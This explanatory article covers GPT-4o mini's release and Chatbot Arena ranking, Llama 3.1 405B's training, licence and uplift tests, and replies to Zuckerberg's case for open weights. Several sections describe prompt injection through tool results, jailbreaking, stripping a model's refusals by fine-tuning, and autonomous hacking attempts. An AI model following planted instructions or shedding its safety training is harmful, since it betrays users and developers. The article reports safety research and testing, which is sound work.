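# GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Zuckerberg's open-source essay, July 2024

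## OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the leading models of July 2024

GPT-4o mini is a small language model that the American company OpenAI released on 18 July 2024. It made paid access to capable AI very cheap. Five days later Meta, the owner of Facebook, let anyone download its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, and keep it permanently. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the decision in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", and people who worry about AI safety responded within days.

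A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4o mini private and sells access to the model over the internet, which makes it a closed model. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights. Zuckerberg calls such models open source AI, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves that term for systems that meet stricter conditions.

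Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and companies charge by the token. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), equates a million tokens with roughly 2,500 pages of an ordinary book. Developers can change a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, a common way to improve a small model.

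In July 2024 the frontier models, the most capable at the time, were closed. OpenAI had GPT-4o, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely a month old, and Google had Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic and Google also sold small models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at a fraction of the price. OpenAI's cheap model was the ageing GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveys AI news every week on the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, wrote about these events in two posts. "AI #74" covers GPT-4o mini, the first reactions to it and the rest of the week's news. A post from the day before covers Llama 3.1 and criticizes Zuckerberg's essay in detail. Mowshowitz is not neutral, since he thinks that powerful AI may prove catastrophic and that open weights will become too dangerous as models improve. But he also reports views that oppose his own, and he made forecasts that readers can now check.

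### Price and test scores

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 for Free, Plus and Team users on the day of release, and Enterprise customers were to get it a week later. Developers paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, over 60% less than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *GPT-4o mini*, published on the day of release, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) compared these prices with $0.25 and $1.25 for Claude 3 Haiku, $0.35 and $0.70 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

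Summarizing 5,000 pages of customer letters would take about 2 million tokens of input and, if the summaries were a quarter as long as the letters, half a million tokens of output. The job would have cost $17.50 on GPT-4o (2 × $5 plus 0.5 × $15) and $0.60 on mini (2 × $0.15 plus 0.5 × $0.60), compared with about $1.13 on Haiku and $1.05 on Flash. A firm willing to wait up to a day for the results could halve mini's price. Images cost the same on mini as on GPT-4o because OpenAI made mini use more tokens per picture.

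The low price would have mattered little if the model had been poor. OpenAI published these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 87.0 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 87.2 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
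| MMMU (questions about images) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 50.2 |

OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-4o mini. For each competing model, it used the highest of three scores: the developer's own, the one on the public HELM leaderboard, and the one from OpenAI's rerun.

Short exercises overstate a small model's programming ability, though. GPT-4o mini scored 87% on HumanEval but only 4% on Aider Polyglot, a harder programming test. The Aider Polyglot results, which Willison passed on in January 2025, also included scores of 48% for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 and 62% for OpenAI's o1.

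### Chatbot Arena and its critics

The result that caused a stir came from Chatbot Arena, a website then run by the research organisation LMSYS, where members of the public compare models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt and gets two answers side by side, labelled A and B, from models that the site picks. The visitor may carry on the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

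To turn votes into a ranking, the Arena gives each model a rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines the chance that one model beats the other. If the gap is d points, the higher-rated model wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 10 points gives about 51%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%. Models next to each other in the ranking can therefore be almost impossible to tell apart. The Arena calculates the ratings by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable, which is called fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Unlike a simple win percentage, the rating accounts for the strength of a model's opponents.

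A week after GPT-4o mini's release, Mowshowitz found it in second place in the Arena. At one point it tied for first with the full GPT-4o, according to the electronics news site EEWorld. When Mowshowitz asked his Twitter readers about the ranking, the consensus was that nobody believed it and that it mainly discredited the Arena. He doubted that anyone had rigged the vote, and guessed that OpenAI had been optimising for Arena results or for something that went along with them. But a developer who posts as Sully found that mini beat Haiku and the older Llama 3 on private tests and, with careful prompts, came close to replacing GPT-4o.

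LMSYS released a sample of 1,000 of mini's contests and then, in late August, a statistical correction for style, which its *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. Voters may prefer an answer because it is long and well formatted, so LMSYS recorded how the two answers in each contest differed in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. It divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so that a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then refitted the ratings with these differences as additional predictors of who won. Length had by far the strongest influence, with a weight about eight times that of lists, the next strongest.

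Before the correction, GPT-4o mini shared sixth place with four other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. After it, Claude rose to fourth, Llama stayed sixth and GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh. On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Layout seems to have affected its overall rank more than length did. Correcting for length alone lowered it to eighth, while correcting only for headings, bold type and lists lowered it to eleventh.

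Mowshowitz's readers were therefore right that something was inflating the score, but mini still ranked eleventh after the correction, just behind Claude 3 Opus, for which Anthropic charged a hundred times as much per input token. The correction may also be too large. LMSYS itself pointed out that an answer which reasons step by step is both longer and better, and the method cannot fully separate length from quality. In 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models had become more expressive.

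A more damaging criticism concerned the companies rather than the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. This practice inflates scores because ratings carry random error. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest of their ratings will on average be about two standard errors too high.

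Singh and colleagues also found that data from the contests, which is useful for training, went mostly to the owners of closed models. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They tested the effect of this data by training models on mixtures that contained different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They asked the organisers to publish every score once a company submits a model, and to limit each company to about three private versions. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their complaint began with the treatment of one of Cohere's models.

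None of this proves that OpenAI tuned mini for the Arena. The study names OpenAI among the companies that gained most from private testing, and a footnote in the July 2024 announcement says that the favourable Arena result belonged to "an earlier version" of mini. Both facts are consistent with Mowshowitz's guess but don't confirm it. Mini's high place on the Arena did show that many people liked its answers, which is useful to know about a model for everyday chat but of little use to a programmer.

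### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI also used mini to introduce a safety technique. Most products that rely on a language model feed it text from several parties. The developer writes a system message that sets the product's rules, and the customer writes user messages. The model may also call on tools, such as a search engine, whose output joins the same stream of tokens. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., April 2024) argued that many attacks on these products worked because models often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. This allows prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read.

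They proposed ranking instructions by source, with system messages first, user messages second, the model's own earlier outputs third and tool results last. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the customer asks for replies in Spanish, the model should comply, because the request doesn't conflict with the developer's rules. If the customer asks it to become a gardening adviser instead, the model should ignore the request, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

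OpenAI later put a separate developer message between system and user, so the system message now belongs to OpenAI. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting rule exactly. The rule starts with the set of all possible answers and goes down the ranks. At each rank, it keeps only the answers that also satisfy the new instruction, or skips that instruction if no answers would be left. For example, if the system message demands French, the user wants fewer than fifty words and a web page calls for English, the model should answer in French in fewer than fifty words. OpenAI has since added another layer to its written rules for its models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user, guideline, where root stands for the rules that no message can override.

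Wallace and colleagues found that putting the ranking of instructions in the system message worked much less well than training the model to follow it. They trained it on examples of both compliance and resistance. For compliance, they split requests such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish into separate instructions (write a poem, use Spanish, make it twenty lines) and placed these at different ranks. The model learned to give the answer that the whole request would have received. For resistance, they had another model write conflicting low-ranking instructions, and trained the target model to answer as if those instructions were absent. They treated every instruction in web pages and other tool results as one to ignore.

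They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a version trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attack rose by as much as 63%. It rose by as much as 34% on types of attack deliberately left out of the training, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to resist particular attacks. Scores on ordinary tests of ability hardly changed, but the model refused some harmless requests, especially ones that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to strong adversaries, and Willison suspected the same of mini. Mowshowitz reports that a well-known tester who goes by Pliny the Prompter quickly got mini to break its rules.

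To test whether models put the system message first when nobody is trying to trick them, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions about format. For instance, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. GPT-4o mini followed the system message 45.8% of the time, the best result of the six. GPT-4o reached 40.8%, Claude 29.9% and Qwen, the weakest, 9.6%. Mini followed a single instruction about 85% of the time when nothing contradicted it, so inability to count sentences explains only a small part of its failures. The experiment was not designed to show whether the new training explains mini's lead over GPT-4o.

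Later results are better on average but vary widely. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5 mini failed in 15.9% of cases across 16 tests. After they trained it further against another model that kept searching for its weak points, the failure rate fell to 5.9%. Against human testers who adapted to the model's replies, the rate fell from 36.2% to 11.8%. Users liked the retrained model's chat responses slightly less.

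The security researchers McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts between instructions. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.2% to 67.1%. On average, the models failed in 15.4% of conflicts between system and user, and in 30.4% of those between the user and the result of a tool. Open-weight models failed in 44.5% of the tool conflicts, compared with 20.7% for closed models. Llama 3.1 8B was the smallest model in the family Meta released in July 2024. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that it followed the system message in only 13% of conflicts and usually followed the user instead.

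These tests differ too much in difficulty to show a trend. The tool figure is the most worrying, because a model that reads emails from strangers and can also send email needs to fail far less often than three times in ten. A chatbot that answers in the wrong language is a nuisance by comparison.

### The forecast about small models

Mowshowitz thought GPT-4o mini had made almost every earlier model obsolete for most purposes, since most tasks do not need the most capable model available. He expected small models to keep getting better, faster and cheaper even if the leading models stopped improving. He welcomed this because cheap models are useful and help safety research, but he warned that small models would probably become dangerous too in time. He thought it unlikely that any existing model, including mini, would still be a good choice in a year, and he was certain that none would be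 in two years.

GPT-4o mini was in ChatGPT for ten months, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4.1 mini on 14 May 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT in February 2026, together with GPT-4o. Developers could still buy GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI did not announce its shutdown until 14 October 2026, setting the date for 14 January 2027. It advises remaining customers to move to GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists Luna, released on 22 September 2026, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The firm with 5,000 pages of letters would pay $0.45 with Luna instead of $0.60 with mini. So Mowshowitz was right that nobody starting fresh two years later had good reason to pick mini, even if some customers kept it, perhaps because switching models in working software is a chore.

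Low-end prices have fallen less than one might have expected. In July 2024 OpenAI could point to a 99% drop in the price per token from a weaker 2022 model. Over the 26 months from mini to Luna, the input price fell by a third and the output price by a sixth. Luna is also a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps count as output. If they came to more than 300,000 tokens on the firm's job, Luna would be more expensive than mini.

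The larger change is in how capable a model the money buys. OpenAI recommends the same small model as the replacement for the full GPT-4o, which cost the firm $17.50 for its summaries in July 2024.

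## Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B: training, licence and safety tests

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024, together with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a 92-page paper by Meta's Llama team, describes the work.

### How Meta trained the model

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses every weight for every token. The main alternative, a mixture of experts, passes each token through only some of the weights, so a large model takes less computation to run. Meta chose the dense design because it is simpler and trains more stably. Mowshowitz concluded that Meta had relied on the model's size, plenty of good data and competent execution, with no secret technique.

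In the first stage, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in 15.6 trillion tokens of text, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Half of the text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in many languages. Much of it came from the web, and none was newer than the end of 2023. Meta removed adult sites and pages full of personal information. It also removed duplicates, including any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It used Llama 2 to judge the quality of sample pages, then trained smaller models on those judgements to sort the rest.

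To decide how large the model should be, Meta trained many small ones, with 40 million to 16 billion weights, and worked out which size made the best predictions for a given amount of computing. Meta then extended the trend to the full amount of computing it planned to use, which gave a best size of 402 billion weights, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Small departures from the best size made little difference to performance, so Meta settled on 405 billion.

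Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips work in step, so a single faulty one can halt the whole job. Over one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, and about 78% of the unexpected stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because Meta had automated most of the recovery, its engineers had to intervene heavily only three times, and the system still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

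A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Meta turned the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B into an assistant in six rounds of further training. In each round, people compared pairs of answers, recorded how strongly they preferred the better one, and sometimes edited it to improve it. Meta used these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The latest chat model then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one the reward model scored highest. Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these answers and on other examples, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

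Each round ended with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, the method divides the probability that the model being trained gives it by the probability that the model gave it before this step, then takes the logarithm. The result is p for the preferred answer and q for the rejected one. Training mainly reduces −log σ(0.1 × (p − q)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This quantity shrinks as the model shifts probability from rejected answers to preferred ones. Meta found that this took less computing than a standard reinforcement learning method and produced a model that followed instructions better.

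Models generated most of the data for these later stages. Early batches contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, which Meta filtered out or rebalanced. Mowshowitz suspected that subtler quirks had slipped through, since Meta could correct only the ones it noticed.

### Compute, cost and the legal thresholds

Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they take. For each token, training needs about six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta gives the same figure, almost 50 times the total for the largest Llama 2.

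Lawmakers had begun to use this number to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that amount, and Mowshowitz saw no sign that Meta had limited the training run to stay below it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that amount.

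Meta lists 30.84 million chip-hours for training the 405B model, which would take 78 days with all 16,384 chips running. If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the training would cost between $62 million and $93 million. All three models together took 39.3 million chip-hours, or $79 million to $118 million. Mowshowitz had estimated slightly over $100 million for the main run, until a reader pointed out that the chip-hours implied less. These estimates exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

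### How good it was

Meta published these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Llama 405B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.6 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 51.1 | 46.7 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 80.5 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 88.6 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

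The three large models score nearly the same on MMLU. The gaps are wider on the harder GPQA, where Claude leads Llama by more than eight points. Meta described its model as close to the state of the art, while Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said it was on a par with the best closed models.

Mowshowitz thought LeCun's claim was closer to the truth than earlier claims of its kind, but still not quite true. He judged Llama 3.1 405B the best open-weight model available and close to the frontier, but behind both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in practice. He based this on a small number of user reports, which agreed with one another. Llama did better in Meta's own comparisons, where human judges clearly preferred GPT-4o to it but did not clearly prefer Claude.

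He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had built GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be faster and cheaper than their previous best models, so matching them with a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B was less impressive than it looked. He saw little reason to use Llama as a chatbot, and thought the 70B version would often be good enough. He expected the large model to be most useful for building other models, by distillation or by writing training examples for them.

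### What Meta released and what it withheld

Meta released the weights of all three models in both pre-trained and post-trained versions. It also released Llama Guard 3, a small model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content, and two other filters. Llama Guard cut rule-breaking answers in English by 86% but doubled refusals of harmless requests. Developers can run the models with or without it.

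Few people can run the largest model at home. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 810 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640, so the model needs two servers. Meta also published a compressed version that fits on one. When Mowshowitz asked the 70B model what he would need to run the 405B model, it incorrectly answered 16 gigabytes of memory.

Meta did not release the training data, the code that prepared it, or the code that trained the model. *Case-in-Point*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, lists these omissions and also asks Meta to name its data sources. Without the data and code, outsiders can study and alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

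Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, change and redistribute the model free of charge, under several conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. A company that passes that limit later does not need permission. Anyone who distributes Llama or a product containing it must display the words "Built with Llama". If someone uses Llama or its outputs to train or improve another model and then distributes that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

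The Llama 3 licence, issued three months earlier, had forbidden using the model's outputs to improve any other language model, as the software lawyer Mitchell (2024) shows by comparing the two texts in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*. The new licence allowed this use, which Mowshowitz expected to matter most. Willison welcomed the change in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, although researchers had mostly ignored the ban.

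A separate use policy forbids crime, malware, spam, weapons development, military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. If users break these rules, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model. But Meta cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines, and Mowshowitz doubted that the rules would stop many people, especially abroad.

### The dispute over "open source"

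The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* rejects Zuckerberg's use of the term "open source" based on the licence alone. Open-source software must be free for anyone to use for any purpose, and the organisation's definition prohibits discrimination against persons or groups (point 5) and against fields of endeavour (point 6). A limit on the number of users conflicts with point 5, and a ban on military use conflicts with point 6.

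The training data became a second point of dispute in August 2024, when the organisation published a draft definition of open-source AI. According to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*, the draft required developers to release their code, their weights and enough information about the data for others to copy the model. Meta replied that openness in AI is a matter of degree, and that only a few models met the standard, none of them state of the art. Ali Farhadi, who runs the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, praised the Llama models but agreed that they "are just not open source".

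Meta's objection to the data requirement has some merit, since most developers of leading models disclose far less than it requires. But Meta's reply does not address the complaint about the licence. Meta could have dropped the user limit and the use policy without revealing anything about its data, and the Open Source Initiative had objected to both rules in the Llama 2 licence.

Calling a model "open source" also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, told The Economist that Meta might be abusing the term to benefit from such rules. The largest Llama would have gained little, since the Act does not relax these duties for models that pose systemic risk. The 70B model had more to gain, because its training compute of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP is below the Act's threshold for presuming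 such risk.

### Meta's uplift studies

Before the release, Meta tested whether the model would help people attack computer systems or plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons. It measured uplift, which is how much better people do these tasks with the model than with the internet alone. In his essay, Zuckerberg uses a similar baseline when he compares open models with search engines.

In the cyber study, 62 Meta volunteers, half hacking experts and half novices, attempted two simulated challenges of similar difficulty. They had internet access for both, but could use Llama 3.1 405B only for the second and had no language model for the first. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed and found no significant improvement with the model in either group.

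All the volunteers did the first challenge without the model and the second with it, which makes the result hard to interpret. Practice on the first challenge should have raised scores on the second and made the model look more useful than it was, so the lack of improvement is somewhat reassuring. But tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge would have lowered those scores and made the model look less useful. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have helped to separate these effects.

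The chemical and biological study had a better design, because it compared separate groups. Pairs of people, some with no relevant training and some with a moderate amount, spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. The control pairs used only the internet, while the others also had Llama with web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored four stages of each plan, from obtaining the agent to delivering it, on criteria such as scientific accuracy and the chance of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, nor when it analysed the 70B and 405B models or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It concluded that the release carried a low risk of this kind.

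Meta's finding of "no significant uplift" does not rule out a real effect, because a small study can miss one. Meta says it checked beforehand that the sample was large enough, but it did not report the number of pairs or the size of the differences.

Meta also had the model attack a vulnerable computer on its own. In 23 attempts, Llama 3.1 405B found open ports and network services efficiently but never broke in. The result is direct evidence of the model's limited ability in July 2024 and doesn't depend on how skilfully a volunteer used it.

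Mowshowitz objected that Meta had tested the wrong thing, because once the weights are public, an attacker can use a version that no longer refuses, train it further or connect it to better tools. Testers should therefore give participants such a version. If the model in Meta's study refused to help, the pairs who had it had little more than the internet, and Meta would have found no uplift whatever the model's capabilities. Meta did supply good tools, which meets part of the objection, but it does not say that it removed the refusals.

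He expected little harm from Llama 3.1 405B and thought its direct effects would be good on balance. But he worried that the safety tests would have missed a real danger, and that developers might rely on them for stronger models.

### Testing the model an attacker could make

People who hold a model's weights can remove its safety training. This is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It was the starting point for OpenAI's tests before the company released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier releases for studying only the version that the developer published, citing Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example. Mowshowitz had made much the same criticism.

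They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking contests.

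OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field, even after this training.

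This test was much more demanding than Meta's in one respect, but it used written questions and simulated exercises, whereas Meta had studied people at work. It is therefore better evidence of what an altered model can answer than of what a novice could do with it. OpenAI also tested how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available, and found that on most biology tests another open-weight model scored at or near its level. OpenAI did not give the other models the same hostile training, so it probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

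Even with better testing, comparing each release with existing models can miss a gradual rise in risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that each release can look harmless beside the last while the total risk keeps growing. Their framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, asks developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model. It calls tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before an open release, and recommends unrestricted release only if the risk from altered versions is also acceptable.

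Some developers now release models in stages. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then opened its paid service more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, also recommends safety testing and staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Staging gives a developer time to change its mind before it publishes the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

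Another approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, with no clear effect on its biology scores. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this failure with experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and suspect that the details of the filtering matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning such knowledge as safeguards added after pre-training did. It also says that researchers still lack a rigorous way to estimate the worst that an altered model could do.

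## Zuckerberg's argument that open models are safer, and the replies to it

"Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" begins with Linux, the free operating system that started as an underdog and now dominates servers and, through Android, mobile phones. Zuckerberg expects AI to go the same way and wants Llama to be the standard. He tells developers that open weights let them adapt a model, run it cheaply, keep their data private and avoid depending on a supplier who can change the terms. An open standard would protect Meta from the kind of control that Apple has over iPhone apps, and giving Llama away costs Meta little because it does not make its money by selling access to models. Zuckerberg ends by arguing that open models will spread the benefits of AI, stop a few companies from holding all the power, and be safer than closed models, the claim that drew most of the replies.

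### Harm without malice or mistakes

Zuckerberg divides the harm AI can do into unintentional harm, which the people running the system did not mean to cause, and intentional harm, in which someone uses the system to hurt others. Unintentional harm includes both bad advice and the loss of control over a powerful machine.

Mowshowitz objected that Zuckerberg treats every harm as the work of a bad actor or the result of an error, when harm can also come from everyone following their own incentives. If one firm lets its AI make decisions without human approval and so moves faster than its rivals, the rivals have to drop human approval too. People then lose control of the decisions, even though nobody made an error or meant any harm. Mowshowitz feared that open weights would leave no way to restrain such competition short of monitoring every computer.

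On the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) raised a similar worry in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wrote that debates about AI focus on deliberate uses, good and bad, and neglect effects that build up too gradually for decision-makers to notice.

Zuckerberg could classify such harm as unintentional, but his remedy for unintentional harm is inspecting the model, which does not change the incentives of the people who use it. He gave an example of this problem in a second essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in August 2026. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he wrote, any lab that does not let its system use a lot of computing power to do so will fall behind. He proposes a balance of power among many labs and AI agents. That might stop one system from dominating, but it would not help a lab that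 wants to slow down without falling behind. Closed labs face the same pressure, so the objection identifies a gap in Zuckerberg's scheme but does not prove that open models are worse.

### Inspection and repair

Zuckerberg says open systems should cause less unintentional harm because many people can examine them, as they do with open-source software. Programmers call this Linus's law, after the creator of Linux: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

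Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, an AI safety researcher who strongly supports software freedom and dislikes OpenAI's secrecy, accepted part of this argument in a reply three days after the essay. He agreed that anyone can test Llama and that a repair made by fine-tuning can spread to other users, but he objected that Meta kept the training data to itself. If a model does slight harm to each of a billion people, the harm may go unnoticed for years. The cause could lie in Meta's data, a developer's later fine-tuning or the instructions a product gives the model, and outsiders may not be able to see any of these. Some faults go back to pre-training, which few organisations besides Meta can afford to repeat. And if a model suddenly shows a dangerous ability and escapes control, it is too late to report a bug. He wrote that "given enough fingers, all catastrophes are shallow", meaning that wider access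 makes it more likely that somebody will be reckless.

Mowshowitz thought the comparison with Linux also failed because a flaw in Linux mostly hurts the person running it, who therefore wants it fixed. He argued that a company whose AI harms other people has less reason to care. Bateman and colleagues add that programmers can work out what a program will do from its source code, but nobody can yet understand a model's weights as fully.

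In Zuckerberg's defence, nearly all of this applies to closed models too. OpenAI also hides its training data, and outsiders cannot examine GPT-4o's weights. Open models are therefore easier to inspect, but they are harder to repair. The owner of a closed model can replace a faulty version for every customer at once. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains that nobody can do this with weights that people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral, for instance, released a model over BitTorrent, a network with no central owner where users pass files directly to one another.

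After two years of public scrutiny, open models were more vulnerable than closed ones to at least one kind of attack. In the 2026 tests by McCauley, Kan and Martin, they followed instructions planted in tool results about twice as often. Differences in size and training may explain some of that gap.

### The search engine as a baseline

Models learn largely from text that is already on the internet, so Zuckerberg asks whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with information from a search engine. Researchers call this difference marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues defined it in 2024 as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If a poisoner's chance of success is 1% with a search engine and 1.2% with a model, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. AIPGWG (2024), a working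 group on AI policy, quoted the definition in its advice to the US government.

The method stops people from blaming a model for dangers that existed before it. NTIA adopted it so that the government would not treat open models more strictly than other systems that pose similar risks. But the answer depends on the baseline, and Bateman and colleagues treat choosing one as an unsolved research problem. A search engine is a fair baseline for a model that mainly explains things, but a poor one for a model that acts, because a search engine doesn't take such actions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models took some 17,600 actions during an attack on another company's computers.

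Comparing an open model with web search can also overstate the risk it adds, if criminals can already trick a closed model of the same ability into helping them. But a baseline that includes every existing model rises with each release, so the gradual growth in risk that Tse and colleagues warned of can go unnoticed. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, the total grows to 2.6 times its original level.

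Developers therefore need both comparisons, one with the latest alternatives and one with a fixed date in the past. Both are hard to make. Meta's own uplift studies found no significant effect but could have missed one, and NTIA called it "extremely difficult" to put numbers on marginal risks and benefits, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

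### Large defenders and small attackers

Zuckerberg argues that a balance of power would limit deliberate harm. If everyone has similar models, he says, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check by running theirs on far more computers. He gives the example of Meta, which uses AI on a large scale to protect its social networks.

Mowshowitz replied that Meta copes with its attackers because its tools are better than theirs. Giving them the same tools would remove that advantage, and Zuckerberg does not explain why extra computing power would make up for the loss. Farrugia-Roberts pointed out that a small attacker would most likely have a dangerous model only because a large company had released it.

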